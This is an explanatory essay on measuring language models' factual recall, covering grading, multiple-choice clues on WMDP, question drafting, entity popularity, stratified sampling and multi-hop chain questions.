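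Li's questions about researchers begin "In computer science", which helps distinguish them from chemists with the same name. This also leaves a model with only 14 fields to guess from, so a full point also requires a detail such as a paper or a co-author. Another language model grades the reply by comparing it with a record of the person's institutions, best-known papers, named systems, usual conferences and frequent co-authors. Li's wording explicitly lets the model say that it doesn't know the person.

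This works well for papers and systems. A model is unlikely to name EbbRT, one of Dan Schatzberg's systems, unless it has read about him. But the grader also accepts conferences, and Schatzberg's record includes ISCA and ASPLOS, two of the main conferences in computer architecture. A model that guesses his field could therefore guess a conference and get the full point. Accepting only papers, systems and co-authors would prevent most of these guesses from earning the point. Any such list might still give only half a point to a model that names a real but minor paper.

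### Free answers and multiple choice

The questions so far leave the model to write its own answer, but tests of dangerous knowledge often give it four options. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that used the 408 questions of WMDP-Chem, the chemistry counterpart of WMDP-Bio. The model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it rated most likely. The model could not say that it didn't know, and a random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

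Multiple-choice options also contain clues to the answer. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the benchmark's options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%).

Some of those choices probably drew on real biology. One of the 405 questions is about an enzyme in influenza viruses, and one of the options correctly describes what the enzyme does, as a textbook would. A model with some general knowledge of virology can pick that option without seeing the question, so picking it isn't good evidence that the model knows the answer to the question.

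Besides removing these 405 questions, O'Brien and colleagues made a cloze version of the test, in which the model sees the question but not the list of options. They calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and took the most likely one as the model's answer. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

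| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 answerable from the options | The other 868 | Cloze version (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Model trained with the strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | Near chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

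The question format changes how models rank as well as what they score. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full test but does not beat it on the cloze version, and Tulu-3 overtakes Llama 3.1. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings on popular general benchmarks change significantly when models write their own answers and another model compares them with a reference answer. Grades from this method also agreed with human grading better than multiple-choice scores did.

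The cloze version is a compromise, since the model still can't decline to answer and random guessing would still get 25% right. It may also miss some knowledge, because a model can know the answer but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it.

The 868 remaining questions still contain clues. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B got about 34% of them right from the options alone. The strongly filtered model scored 34.7% when it could also see the questions, so its score is little evidence that it knows any of the answers. However, it is much smaller and may be worse at using the clues.

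These clues matter much less when scores are high. A model that got all 405 questions right and guessed randomly on the rest would score about 49%. On the full WMDP-Bio, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78.1% for a coding model and 83–86% for three others, so all four must have learned a good deal of the material. The full test can therefore give evidence that a model has this knowledge, but it is badly suited to showing that a model lacks it, because a score near 50% could come from a model that has learned many of the answers or from one that has learned very few and is good at choosing between options.

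One advantage of multiple choice is that a model may recognise an answer it failed to produce by itself, so an evaluator looking for every trace of dangerous knowledge might sensibly use both formats. Free answers are better for finding out what a model can recall.

### From a poor draft to a sound question

One of Li's sample questions is about Eliot, a small town in Maine, and the official answer is 1810. The table starts from a much worse draft of that question and removes one fault at a time. Two of the faults are easy to introduce while trying to improve the question.

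| Draft | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| How old is Eliot? | The answer changes every year, and the model has to do a subtraction | Ask for the date |
| When was Eliot founded? | There are other places called Eliot | Add the county and state |
| When was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, founded? | "1810" and "the early nineteenth century" are both right | Ask for the year |
| In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, founded? | "Founded" could mean the first settlement or the legal creation of the town | Name the event |
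| In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, incorporated, ten years before Maine became a state? | Maine became a state in 1820, so the model can work out the answer | Delete the clue |
| In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, incorporated: 1790, 1810, 1830 or 1850? | A guess is right a quarter of the time | Remove the options and let the model abstain |

The result is: "In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, incorporated? If you don't know, say so."

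Li's version asks when the town "was founded". Settlers had lived there since the seventeenth century, when it was part of the neighbouring town of Kittery, so a date from the 1600s would also be defensible. Asking when the town was "incorporated" leaves one correct year, which the writer can check against two independent sources, such as state records and a local history.

The county and state still make the year easier to guess, because many towns in Maine date from the decades around 1800. A model that has stored this pattern might guess the right year a few times in a hundred. Asking for the full date of incorporation would make a lucky guess very unlikely, but fewer sources give the day, and a model that has stored only the year would fail.

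## Choosing how well known the subject should be

Eliot is a small town, and a model that cannot give its year of incorporation may still have stored that year for hundreds of larger towns. A test limited to places like Eliot, where the model does badly, or to capital cities, where it does well, shows little about where the model's knowledge ends. To find that boundary, an evaluator needs subjects on both sides of it, and a way to predict which ones the model has stored facts about. The usual predictor is *entity popularity*, which is how well known the subject of the question is.

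### Why popularity predicts recall

Popularity is a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the model's training text, which is harder to measure. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this more directly. They ran a program that recognises the names of people, places and things over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. On TriviaQA, the open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

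Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of TriviaQA questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and both did badly on questions that had few to begin with. Removing the documents cut the training text by about 30%, which made the second model slightly worse in general, but that probably explains only a small part of the drop. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so those questions are not harder to understand.

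Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, suggest a mechanism. A network stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the stored facts overlap and interfere with each other. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. To test this, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

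$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The fit explains 60% of the variation. It is consistent with the proposed mechanism without proving it, since Smith and colleagues could not vary the training text. The coefficients imply that a model with ten times as many parameters gains about as much as it would from a topic with 1,600 times as many works.

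Because the curve is S-shaped, popularity matters most when quality is near the middle of the range. Ten times as many works on a topic raise quality by about 11 points when it is near 0.5, but by only about 4 when it is near 0.9. Popularity can therefore seem unimportant for a strong model. Quality rose with the number of works on the topic in 37 of the 38 models, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average, the correlation was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to nearly all its references being correct whatever the topic. Yet the same model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, so a good average can hide a weakness on obscure topics.

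### Measures of popularity

Few evaluators can spend weeks processing terabytes of text, and many developers don't publish their training text. So in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which anyone can look up. Other researchers have counted the links to an article or the statements in a Wikidata record. Each measure has a different weakness.

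| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia article | People may read a lot about a subject on which little has been written |
| Links or statements | Wikipedia links to the subject, or facts in its Wikidata record | Contributors can add many entries for things that few other texts mention |
| Word frequency | Uses of the subject's name in ordinary text | Chad is a country and a first name |
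| Documents with subject and answer | Documents in a training corpus that mention both | Slow to compute, and many of the documents don't state the fact |
| Subject and relation together | Passages that give this kind of fact about this subject | A program has to extract the facts, and it misses many |

When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their matching documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. For closed models, document counts from a public corpus are still a fair substitute for counts from the undisclosed training text, because different collections of training text cover much the same facts. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

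A more serious problem is that a famous subject can have obscure facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) extracted facts from the introductions of Wikipedia articles and counted how often each subject appeared overall and with each relation, or kind of fact. In their set of 14,837 questions, George H. W. Bush appears more often than 89% of subjects, but Bush paired with his education appears more often than only 42% of subject-relation pairs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when both counts were above the median, but did poorly when both were low.

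Maekawa and colleagues found that accuracy rose consistently with both of their counts but not with page views. This is partly expected, because page views measure how much people read about a subject, while a model learns from what people write. The comparison may also favour the new counts, because Maekawa and colleagues chose their questions to cover a wide range of subject-relation counts but did not do the same for page views. The new counts also have a gap for obscure subjects, since the program found no matching fact for 65% of the questions Mallen and colleagues wrote.

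Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that counts of the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both subject and answer. A reasonable compromise is to use page views to draw the sample, then count matching documents in a public corpus only for the chosen questions.

### The first benchmarks built around popularity

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA, their benchmark of about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, all generated from Wikidata. Correlations between the subject's popularity and right answers ranged from roughly 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. Even at 0.4, popularity accounts for only about 16% of the variation in whether an answer is right. It can predict the score on a group of questions fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model has stored any particular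 fact.

Model size made little difference on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly learn more about popular subjects. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, which would hide differences in how many facts the models had stored. Models did well on relations where a few answers are common, such as country and sport, and accuracy on the country questions showed no trend with the subject's popularity.

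Later results suggest that model size helps more than PopQA implied. Among the real papers that models recalled in a study by Smith and colleagues, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models recall less-known facts, although they may still be unable to recall the most obscure ones.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted subjects into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. They ranked films and other titles by votes on the website IMDb, which put 767 titles in the "head", 4,113 in the "torso" and more than 7.5 million in the "tail". They asked the same questions about equal numbers of subjects from each group, 18,171 questions in all. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of the questions about the head, 33.4% of those about the torso and 19.0% of those about the tail.

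Sun and colleagues also told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 23.3% of head questions but only 15.9% of tail questions, because it abstained much more often on the tail. Of the questions it did answer, the share it got wrong rose from 37% to 46%. An evaluator who counted only wrong answers would conclude that GPT-4 was more reliable on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. Llama 2 70B abstained less on the tail than GPT-4 did, and its wrong answers rose from 30.3% of head questions to 38.6% of tail questions.

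The three groups don't mean the same thing in every field, because a subject in the academic head is well known only compared with other academic subjects. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of questions about head films but only 15.8% of those about the academic head. It did better even on the tail of a general database drawn from Wikipedia, at 27.3%. To compare different kinds of subject, an evaluator needs one measure of how well known they are, with the same cut-off points for all of them.

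### Popularity in newer models

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to list every fact they could about a subject instead of answering fixed questions. They compared each list with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. They define recall as the share of these reference facts that the list covers, and precision as the share of listed facts that the reference text supports. For three models, they compared results across 600 subjects, grouped by whether they had fewer than 20, 20–49, or 50 or more Wikidata statements.

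| Model | Recall: low, middle, high popularity | Precision: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 34%, 47% | 69%, 64%, 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35%, 37%, 47% | 37%, 43%, 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9%, 9%, 9% | 46%, 43%, 43% |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of what it listed had support. This probably doesn't mean it is less reliable on any given question about a famous person. According to the prompt, a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one perhaps 5 or 10, which encourages longer lists for famous subjects. When Giordano and Razniewski changed those numbers in another experiment, asking for more facts lowered GPT-5.4's precision from 66% to between 52% and 55%. A true statement also counts as unsupported if the retrieved passages don't contain it, and that may happen more often with subjects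 that have been written about a great deal. Fixed questions avoid the effect of list length because they test the same fact about every subject.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) report in *Memory vs. Context?* that the effect of popularity disappears in some models, but they did not test closed-book recall. They told a model something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital and recorded how often it gave the real one. They measured popularity by how common the country's name is in ordinary text. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the real capital clearly more often when the country's name was more common. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, the rate rose from 11% for the tenth of countries with the rarest names to 75% for the tenth with the most common. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two newer open models, the rate did not rise with popularity.

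Both Qwen models usually repeated the false capital. The smaller one gave the real capital at most 2.4% of the time in any popularity group, and the larger one at most 16%, which leaves little room for popularity to make a difference. Both had stored the capitals, because when the question was reworded to begin "Of course", they favoured the real one about 95% of the time despite the false statement. The low rates can't fully explain the lack of a popularity effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model, before its training as an assistant, chose the real capital 21–32% of the time and also showed no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's very large training set may have fixed even the rarer countries firmly in memory, or that word frequency may be a poor guide to what the training set contained.

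The result is therefore about when a model answers from memory instead of following its prompt. Without the false statement, every tested model with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals. Every country is also well known compared with a river like the Bolshaya Khopa. Popularity may well stop mattering once a fact has appeared often enough in a model's training data, as the curve of Smith and colleagues would predict, but that is no reason to expect Qwen3 to recall facts about obscure rivers as well as facts about famous ones.

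### Drawing the sample

A simple procedure is to divide subjects into *strata*, or ranges of popularity, and ask the same kinds of question in each one.

1. Choose four or five relations that are hard to guess and that apply to both famous and obscure subjects, such as full dates of birth.
2. Take candidate subjects from a database and record their page views.
3. Divide them into strata, with each range about ten times as popular as the one below.
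4. From every stratum, draw the same number of questions at random for each relation.
5. Estimate a guess rate for each relation in each stratum, and correct the scores separately.

Strata are necessary because nearly all subjects are obscure, so a plain random sample would contain hardly any famous ones. Maekawa and colleagues used seven ranges, from fewer than five mentions to more than 1,000, and drew up to 200 facts per relation from each. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, instead took equal numbers from the most and least popular quarters of 20 subject areas. This design shows clearly whether popularity matters, but it leaves out the middle, where the boundary may lie. They found that popularity and the kind of fact predicted recall better than the subject area did, so balancing the relations is more important than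 balancing the subject areas.

If the mix of relations differs between strata, a model can seem to know less about obscure subjects when it doesn't. The model in the earlier example had stored 20% of each kind of fact, but scored 68% on nationalities and 20% on birthdays. Suppose the same is true in every stratum, but the popular stratum is four-fifths nationalities and the obscure stratum is four-fifths birthdays. The model will then score 58% on the popular stratum and 30% on the obscure one.

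The guess rate can also vary with popularity. Suppose always answering "American" is right for 60% of the famous people in a test but only 30% of the obscure ones, and a model scores 68% and 37% on the two groups. Applying the earlier correction to each group separately gives stored shares of 20% and 10%. Using the average guess rate of 45% for both groups instead gives 42% and −15%, which greatly exaggerates the difference.

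With 200 questions at one level of popularity, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it makes sense to run a small test first, find where the score falls fastest, and write more questions about subjects of roughly that popularity.

Questions about the most obscure subjects need extra checks. Yuan and colleagues kept only facts whose answers appear in the subject's Wikipedia article, so that a model had a fair chance of having read them. An obscure subject may also share its name with a better-known one. When Sun and colleagues asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Even when the questions are sound, a model may score low partly because it fails to retrieve facts it has stored.

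### Tiers set by reference models

Popularity only predicts a question's difficulty, so Li measured difficulty directly. Six reference models, from a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every candidate question. Li placed each question in the tier of the weakest model that got it right, and put questions that all six got wrong in a seventh tier. When a stronger model missed a question that a weaker one got right, Li usually took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous and dropped it, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

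This method can put rivers and computer scientists on the same scale, although no single popularity measure suits both. Li had noticed that a model could have stored a lot about one researcher and nothing about another with a similar citation count, depending on whether their work had broad impact or consisted of many minor papers. The tiers also help with choosing questions, since those that are much too easy or much too hard for the models under test can't be used to distinguish between them. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 30 points in the fourth tier, but by only 7 in the first and 2 in the seventh.

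The drawback is that the reference models help define the scale used to measure them. The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right and Kimi K2.5, a large open model, got wrong. Gemini 3 models score up to 94% on it, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5 Pro, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the size estimates. Kimi K2.5 is at a disadvantage, because the tier contains only questions it failed. Li also sorted the questions by which models failed them, so the drop in scores from one tier to the next isn't evidence that obscurity makes recall harder. Some of the dropped questions may have been sound ones that a small model happened to know and a large one didn't.

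An evaluator can reduce these problems by using several reference models from different developers at each level, and by excluding them and closely related models from the final comparison. The evaluator can also record page views or document counts, which measure obscurity without depending on any model's answers.

Obscure questions are hard to get from a language model, even a strong one. Li gave GPT-5 a target level of obscurity for each tier, but about 82% of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever the prompt. A model can only write a question with a correct answer if it knows the answer or happens to guess it. When it goes beyond what it knows, it tends to make up the answer, and checking against a source then removes the question. Other models have learned from similar text, so they often know the answers to the questions that remain.

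None of the model-written questions in Li's final set is above the fourth tier. For harder questions, Li chose places and institutions from Wikidata by page views, and researchers from academic databases by citations. A model can still help with the wording once the fact comes from another source. Maekawa and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn database entries into questions, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude the same way.

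## Building questions that chain several facts

A question can also be hard because it joins facts that are easy on their own. For example, to answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" from memory, a model has to recall that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. A question like this is a *chain question*, and each fact is a *link*. The question never names Spielberg, the *middle entity* that connects the links.

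A model may answer a chain question wrongly because it lacks one of the linked facts, or because it has stored them all but failed to combine them, which is a failure of *composition*. Chain questions therefore help to find the knowledge boundary only if the evaluator also asks about each fact separately.

A little algebra shows why the chain score isn't enough. Suppose a model knows every link in a share *K* of the chains and combines the links correctly in a share *c* of those. It guesses the answers to the remaining chains, with guess rate *g*. Leaving aside lucky guesses on chains it fails to combine, its score is

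$$\text{score} = Kc + (1-K)\,g$$

With a guess rate of 5%, a score of 43% could come from a model that has stored every link in 40% of the chains and always combines them. The same score could also come from a model that has stored every link in 80% of the chains but combines them just over half the time.

Right answers are easier to interpret. If the model was unlikely to guess the answer and could not have reached it without the middle entity, it must have stored both links.

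### Asking about each link alone

Researchers often measure failures of composition by the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this as the share of examples for which a model gets both links right but the chain wrong, and credits Press and colleagues with finding the gap in tests of GPT-3 in 2022.

One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a link, because the model may have guessed or the answer may depend on the wording. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used 390 questions that require a model to compare or order the dates of historical events, such as the invention of the telephone and the first powered flight. It counted a composition failure only if the model had answered each sub-question correctly by itself and had given consistent, correct answers about every date across several paraphrases. The paraphrase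 check excluded 15–44% of the cases that had passed on the sub-questions alone. Without it, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model, because the rate included cases where the model did not reliably know the dates.

For chain questions in general, the procedure is as follows.

1. Turn each link into a question of its own, write it in three or four ways, and ask each version several times.
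2. Count a link as known if the model is right every time and as unknown if it is never right. Set aside chains that contain a link with mixed results.
3. Sort the remaining chains into those with every link known and those with at least one link unknown.
4. Ask each chain question in a new conversation, and let the model say that it doesn't know.
5. As a control, ask some of the chain questions again with the facts in the prompt.

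The new conversation keeps the model from seeing the links in its earlier answers. The sorting must be repeated for each model, because two models with the same overall score may know different links.

Repeating a question catches slips and unstable guesses, but a model can also make the same lucky guess every time. If it answers "Canada" for every unfamiliar hill, it will seem to know which country Tadekho Hill is in, however the question is worded. The links must therefore also be facts that a model is unlikely to guess correctly.

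The control tests whether the model can follow the question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a very simple version. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model in the study reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Such a model would fail many chain questions even if it had stored the necessary facts.

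### Shortcuts around the middle entity

A model can sometimes answer a chain question correctly without using the middle entity, for example by linking the subject directly to the answer. The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, and a lot of text about the song mentions her. A model that associates her name with the song can give the right answer without working out that John Lennon performed it.

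The other shortcut is to guess the answer from the relation alone. If a question asks where the director of a film was born, and the answer should be a country, "the United States" is a good guess for almost any Hollywood film. This is the prompt bias that Cao and colleagues found in single-fact questions, and adding a second link to the chain doesn't remove it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested for both shortcuts by deleting part of the question. They built 82,020 two-link questions from Wikidata and gave each model two shortened versions of every question. For the "Imagine" question, these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The share was probably higher among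 questions the models could answer, because the filter removes a question only when the model gives the right answer.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly connected two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or in which an entity's name appeared inside the name of an earlier one. These checks don't require running a model, so the same chains can be used for every model. But Wikidata records only a small part of what people write, so two entities with no direct connection there can still appear together in thousands of documents.

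A stronger check is to search a large public corpus for documents that mention both the subject and the final answer, and to drop the chain if there are any. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in a similar way to measure how often a fact could have appeared in a model's training text. Here the count should be zero for the whole chain, but each link should be common enough for the model to have learned it. For a closed model, a count of zero makes the shortcut less likely but can't rule it out, because the model's training text may include documents that the public corpus lacks.

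Evaluators can also link facts that people rarely write about together. Numbers are useful for this, as in "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Few documents are likely to connect Tesla's age with the periodic table, and there are enough possible ages and elements to make a correct guess unlikely. An evaluator can aim for a guess rate below 5% for both the intermediate number and the final answer.

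Pooling results from different kinds of chain is risky, even with shortcuts removed. Yu and colleagues note that in earlier tests designed to exclude shortcuts, success varied widely with the type of entity, even when models knew the individual facts. The average score on such a test therefore depends heavily on which entity types it includes.

### How many links models can combine

A model that reasons in text before answering can write the intermediate answer, such as "Steven Spielberg", and then recall his birth year, which splits the chain into two single-fact questions. Most research on composition therefore makes the model answer immediately.

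Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models this way, with chains of up to six links between popular entities. They counted a chain in a model's results only if the model got every link right when asked about each one separately. The three large models they reported in detail, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly combined the links from memory in only 37–64% of two-link chains and at most 12% of chains with four or more links.

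The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave the entities invented names, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models then got every two-link chain right and at least 94% of three-link chains. They understood chain questions, so their failures from memory must have another cause. Longer chains were hard even with the facts in the prompt. At six links, Kimi got 29% right and the other two did no better than chance.

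Closed models have also struggled to combine facts from memory, though their scores come from different questions and can't be compared directly with these. On a set of questions whose intermediate answers are numbers, and where guessing succeeds less than 5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-link questions and 34% of three-link questions correctly without written reasoning. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-link questions. Missing facts explain few of these errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single links right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

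The Gemini scores depended on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The filler gave the model more room to compute without letting it write anything useful, and the scores fell to 46% and 18% without it. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns thinking off, so the tester used a workaround and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. If some reasoning stayed hidden, the scores are too high.

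OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to manage longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten questions, asking each one at least 20 times with no reasoning. Several of the questions identify a capital city, each in a different way, whose airport is named after an inventor. They all then ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

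| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last row shows a composition failure. Astra has surely stored the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet its score fell from 62% to 20% when the question referred to the city as Einstein's birthplace instead of naming it. The post estimates that Astra can chain four or five links when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can chain two or three. These estimates are rough impressions from a few questions. The prompt also required a one-word answer, so neither model could abstain. Guesses would be right fairly often, because most surnames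 have four to ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. This may partly explain Sol's 30% in the first row.

Scores on lookup tasks shouldn't be mixed with these results, because a lookup task tests whether a model can follow a series of steps, and even a perfect score is no evidence of stored facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tests what the model can do without written reasoning, reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, on a task where GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

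### Why stored links fail to combine

A model can answer each link of a chain correctly and still get the whole chain wrong. For example, it may name the director of *Jaws* and give Spielberg's birth year, but fail when asked what year the director of *Jaws* was born. The model has every fact it needs, so if the question and the scoring are sound, the failure must lie in using the first answer to find the second.

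One could reasonably call this a failure of recall instead. The question "When was Steven Spielberg born?" contains the name that normally prompts the date, whereas the chain question doesn't. On this view, the model has stored the date but can't retrieve it without the name. The fact is stored on either description, so the evaluator shouldn't count the failure as a gap in the model's knowledge.

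Biran and colleagues found evidence for this inside several models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it usually worked out the middle entity in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. If the middle entity emerges too late, the layers that could have supplied the second fact may already have run. To test this, they copied the model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model ran the layers between them again. In up to 66% of the failed chains, at least one such move produced the right answer, though this is a best case because it counts the most successful pair of layers for each question. The move adds no outside information, so the right answers must have come from what the model had already stored.

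But poor timing can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, forming 693 two-link chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-link question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the links. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 paraphrases.

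The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the new chains when allowed to reason step by step. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. If layer order were the only problem, they should have answered about half of the chains correctly, because the facts would be stored in the right order about half of the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first links in its early layers and the second links in later ones, but its score without reasoning stayed close to chance.

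The same models could combine invented facts that had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often correctly answer a question about who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-link questions, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined two links for only some of the people. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of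 two-link questions about the people in that text. It still answered only about 1% correctly for everyone else, although it got 82% of single-fact questions about them right.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its training text includes those people in combined contexts. They suspect the extra text taught the model associations specific to those people instead of a general skill. If so, the 76% may partly reflect a shortcut. The largest model had only 774 million parameters, and all the text was artificial, so the result may not fully apply to large models trained on ordinary writing.

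Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation that fits most of these findings. They trained a small model on symbolic facts and on some of the chains those facts could form. The model learned to answer new chains if their second link had also been the second link of a chain in training. If that link had appeared only as a separate fact, the model failed, however long it was trained. The lower layers identified the middle entity correctly in both cases. But training on a separate fact had taught the upper layers only to output an answer that had already been found, not to look up that fact from a middle entity.

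This would explain why the question about Kevin works. Many texts use the fact of who created Python in passing, so the model has been trained to retrieve it in different contexts, and it doesn't matter that Kevin is new. In the marriage experiment, the second link was a spouse's birthplace, which had appeared in the training data only as a separate fact.

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem in their small model by sending its internal state through the same layers twice. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests that a similar loop may explain Astra's results. The comparison with Sol can't confirm this, since the two models presumably differ in many other ways.

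If a model needs practice using a fact as the second link in a chain, obscure middle entities are a particular problem. Texts rarely mention a little-known person on the way to some other fact, so a model may be able to state that person's birth year but not use it in a chain. If scores fall as the middle entities become more obscure, the cause could be missing links, weaker composition or both. The evaluator can separate the two by comparing, at each level of popularity, only chains whose individual facts the model can state.

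Written reasoning reduces the problem. When Yu and colleagues turned thinking on for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it correctly answered 23 of 32 questions it had earlier failed. Their standard prompt had already allowed up to four sentences of reasoning, so these failures aren't directly comparable with those of models that had to answer immediately. An evaluator who mainly wants to know which facts a model has stored can turn thinking on for the chain and see which link it gets wrong. It is still better to leave thinking off when asking about each link separately, as with any recall-only question.

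### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 200 two-link chain questions on which guesses are right 5% of the time. When the evaluator asks about each link separately, the model gets both links right in 90 chains and misses at least one in the other 110. On those 110 chain questions, the model abstains 30 times and gives a specific answer 80 times. If all 80 answers are guesses, about 4 should be right (0.05 × 80), and 4 are. The other 76 are confident wrong answers, or 69% of the 110.

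The agreement between the predicted and actual number of right answers is encouraging but weak evidence, because 80 guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, could easily produce anything from 1 to 8 right answers. A few of the 4 could have come from a shortcut, such as a stored connection between the subject and the answer. If they were lucky guesses, they count as confabulations too, which would raise the total to 80, or 73%.

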